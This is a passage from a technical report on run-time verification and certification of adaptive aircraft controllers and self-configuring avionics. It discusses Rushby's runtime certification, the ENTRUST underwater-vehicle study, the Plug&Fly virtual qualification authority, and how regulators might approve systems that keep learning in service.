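Rushby proposes approving the method of checking instead of a list of changes. Under this approach, called runtime certification, engineers would move some of the verification from the design stage into operation. In a modest version, a program derived from formal analysis checks what the adaptive system proposes to do. In a more ambitious version, the computer constructs a safe controller by treating control as a game against the environment and searching for a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. Regulators would examine the models and trust the automated construction. Rushby argues that engineers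 already trust such tools to analyse designs, so they might also trust them to monitor or construct controllers.

A check for the pitch controller can be very short. Suppose the aircraft is no more unstable than *a* = −2 and the elevator's effectiveness is at least `b_min`. The three-second requirement then holds if this condition is true:

`if 2.0 + b_min * k_new <= -0.77 then accept := true;`

When `b_min` is set to 1 to allow for the loss of half the elevator's effectiveness, the program accepts a gain of −3.0 and rejects −2.5, so it can approve the gain that the change plan could not cover after damage. But the new value of `b_min` has to be supplied to the program, which doesn't account for delay or the limits of the elevator's movement.

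A controller with many gains needs a longer calculation, which may not finish in time. Rushby suggests "anytime" algorithms, which start from a safe default and improve on it until time runs out. He also notes that some analysis tools can produce a certificate, such as a proof, along with their answer. A search program might look for new gains and a Lyapunov function that shows the system is stable with them. A much smaller program would then check the proof, so an error in the search program could not put bad gains into service.

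Rushby presented these ideas in slides, without a trial. He warned that relying on run-time assurance alone might put "too many eggs in one basket", and wanted to combine it with other evidence. That evidence would have to fail independently of the checks, and he considered this independence doubtful unless a specific argument supported it.

### ENTRUST and the underwater vehicle

Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues developed a complete method of this kind, ENTRUST, in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017). It is for software that chooses between configurations, for example by deciding which sensors to switch on. The controller repeatedly monitors the system, analyses the data, plans a new configuration if necessary and carries out the plan.

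Before deployment, engineers use the model checker UPPAAL to prove general properties of this loop, for example that it never gets stuck. They also write an assurance case with gaps for evidence they cannot obtain yet. In operation, the controller measures the unknown quantities and puts them into a probabilistic model of the system. Another model checker, PRISM, calculates which configurations meet the requirements. The results for the chosen configuration fill the gaps, so each new configuration has its own version of the assurance case. Auditors can inspect these versions later, and a human operator can be asked to approve a major change before it is made.

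The main test used a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. For every 10 metres travelled, it had to take at least 20 accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors. If the controller could not find a suitable configuration within two seconds, the vehicle had to stop.

In one run, the vehicle was moving at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on when sensor 3 slowed from four measurements a second to one. Without a change of configuration, the vehicle would have taken only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres. The controller compared 147 configurations (seven sensor combinations at each of 21 speeds). It discarded those that broke either requirement and chose the one with the best balance of energy use and speed, which was sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second.

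A rough calculation shows why that choice was acceptable. The vehicle covers 10 metres in about 3.1 seconds, and the two sensors take 28 measurements between them in that time. At 3 joules each for sensor 1 and 2.4 for sensor 2, the measurements use about 77 joules. Even with another 18 joules for switching both sensors on, the total is about 95 joules, well below the limit of 120. The other requirement is met if at least 71% of the measurements are accurate.

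Checking all the configurations took less than 1.5 seconds of processor time. A second case study tested a currency-trading system that chose between two suppliers for each of six services. Checking its 64 configurations took less than two seconds. If the system found no suitable configuration in time, it placed no order. In both studies, the controller responded correctly to the simulated failures and recoveries.

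Checking time grows exponentially with the size of the system. Five suppliers for each of the six trading services would give 5⁶, or 15,625, configurations. Checking them all would take almost eight minutes at 30 milliseconds each, the upper limit reported for the small system. Calinescu and colleagues consider their version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. They had earlier cut the average checking time for a variant of the underwater vehicle by more than a factor of ten in many scenarios, by storing recent results and checking likely future configurations in advance.

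The method would be hard to transfer to an adaptive flight controller because an airliner, unlike an underwater vehicle, cannot stop and wait for the answer. A pitch controller with a 20-millisecond cycle runs 75 times in 1.5 seconds. If aircraft B restarts with its original gain of −0.5, a pitching motion grows by a factor of about 4.5 in that time.

Calinescu and colleagues also exclude adaptation based on control theory. They assume the requirements are correct and that lower-level control, such as holding the vehicle at its chosen speed, already has its own assurance. ENTRUST might therefore choose between flight modes, but it does not show that a continuously changing gain is safe. When they published it, nobody had tried it in real operation to gather the evidence they thought a regulator would need.

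### Avionics that qualify their own configurations

In *The Concept of an Autonomic Avionics Platform*, Annighoefer, Reinhart and colleagues (2021) apply run-time verification to an airliner's computers. They estimate that engineers must configure about 4,000 functions and peripherals on 50 computers. On their proposed platform, Plug&Fly Avionics, the computers would detect connected equipment, assign each function to a computer, and revise the configuration after a failure or an upgrade.

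The planning program is too complex to develop to a high assurance level, so a separate program checks its plans. The researchers call this program a virtual qualification authority. It works through the following steps:

- The copies of the program on different computers confirm which equipment is really present and agree on a single plan.
- They calculate the probability of each dangerous failure under that plan and compare it with the permitted limit. They also assess security threats.
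- They run the new schedule without connecting it to the actuators, and compare the results with a model of what each function must do.
- If every check succeeds, they agree to release the plan.

Suppose a function has two identical copies, and losing the function would be catastrophic. Annighoefer and colleagues put realistic hardware failure rates at around 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the copies run on separate computers that fail independently, the chance that both fail in a one-hour flight is about 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁹. If the planner puts both copies on one computer, the chance is about 10⁻⁵, and the virtual authority should reject the plan. But like the tool in Rushby's two-computer example, the virtual authority would not detect a shared power supply that is missing from the model.

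Checking a reconfiguration plan is a more limited task than judging a learned control law. The platform combines small software blocks already developed to Level A, and human specialists still approve everything that does not depend on the configuration. Ordinary redundancy provides the required safety and reconfiguration mainly restores spare capacity, so the computers have time to check a plan after a failure.

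Annighoefer and colleagues call a virtual qualification authority incompatible with current certification procedures, but believe it could provide an equivalent level of safety. Some certification objectives require manual review or independent evidence, which a program cannot easily supply. Engineers could avoid the problem by qualifying every configuration in advance, but the platform could then respond only to failures they had considered.

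### Errors in the model and the checker

Run-time verification covers conditions that nobody listed in advance, but only if the model describes them correctly. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that formal guarantees apply to the model, not to the actual system. In their view, the most significant barrier to certification is ensuring that the assumptions made earlier in development agree with the formal model.

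In the Citation trials, the controller sometimes learned the wrong sign for the control's effect, *G*. A checker using the same learned model would have approved the resulting commands, even though those commands would have made the error grow. The checker therefore needs information that does not come from the learning process, such as a limit on *G* that engineers set beforehand. But a limit based on the intact aircraft may be wrong after damage, when the run-time check would be most useful.

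Like a run-time monitor, the checker should need the same assurance level as the function it protects. ENTRUST's case for its model checkers includes their long record of successful use and the researchers' own experience with them. This evidence is reasonable for research, but a regulator would probably not accept it for a Level A function. A small program that only checks proofs would be much easier to qualify than a full model checker, provided engineers can express the safety requirement as a proof the aircraft's computer can check in time.

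### Who would accept the result?

In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2023), Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues propose that regulators approve an autonomous system for limited uses and settings, then revise the approval as they learn more. For example, regulators might first allow an adaptive controller only on cargo flights in calm weather, then extend or withdraw permission depending on the results. Human officials would still make the decisions, but they would need evidence that remains relevant while the controller keeps learning.

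*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes a framework for monitoring drift and overseeing retraining throughout an aircraft's service life. The framework is conceptual, based on a review of standards and interviews with experts. According to the paper, most current certification guidance for AI in aviation is exploratory, and practical guidance for the period after deployment is still vague. The paper also reports that the FAA's roadmap would add oversight of AI that learns in operation, through run-time monitoring and continued safety evaluation. These measures would give human reviewers more evidence but would not let a program approve its own changes.

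Regulators have been more permissive where a failure can do little damage. Calinescu and colleagues cite UK Civil Aviation Authority rules that allowed self-adaptation in some functions of small unmanned aircraft, including power management, flight management and collision avoidance. The aircraft could weigh no more than 20 kilograms and had to stay within the operator's sight.
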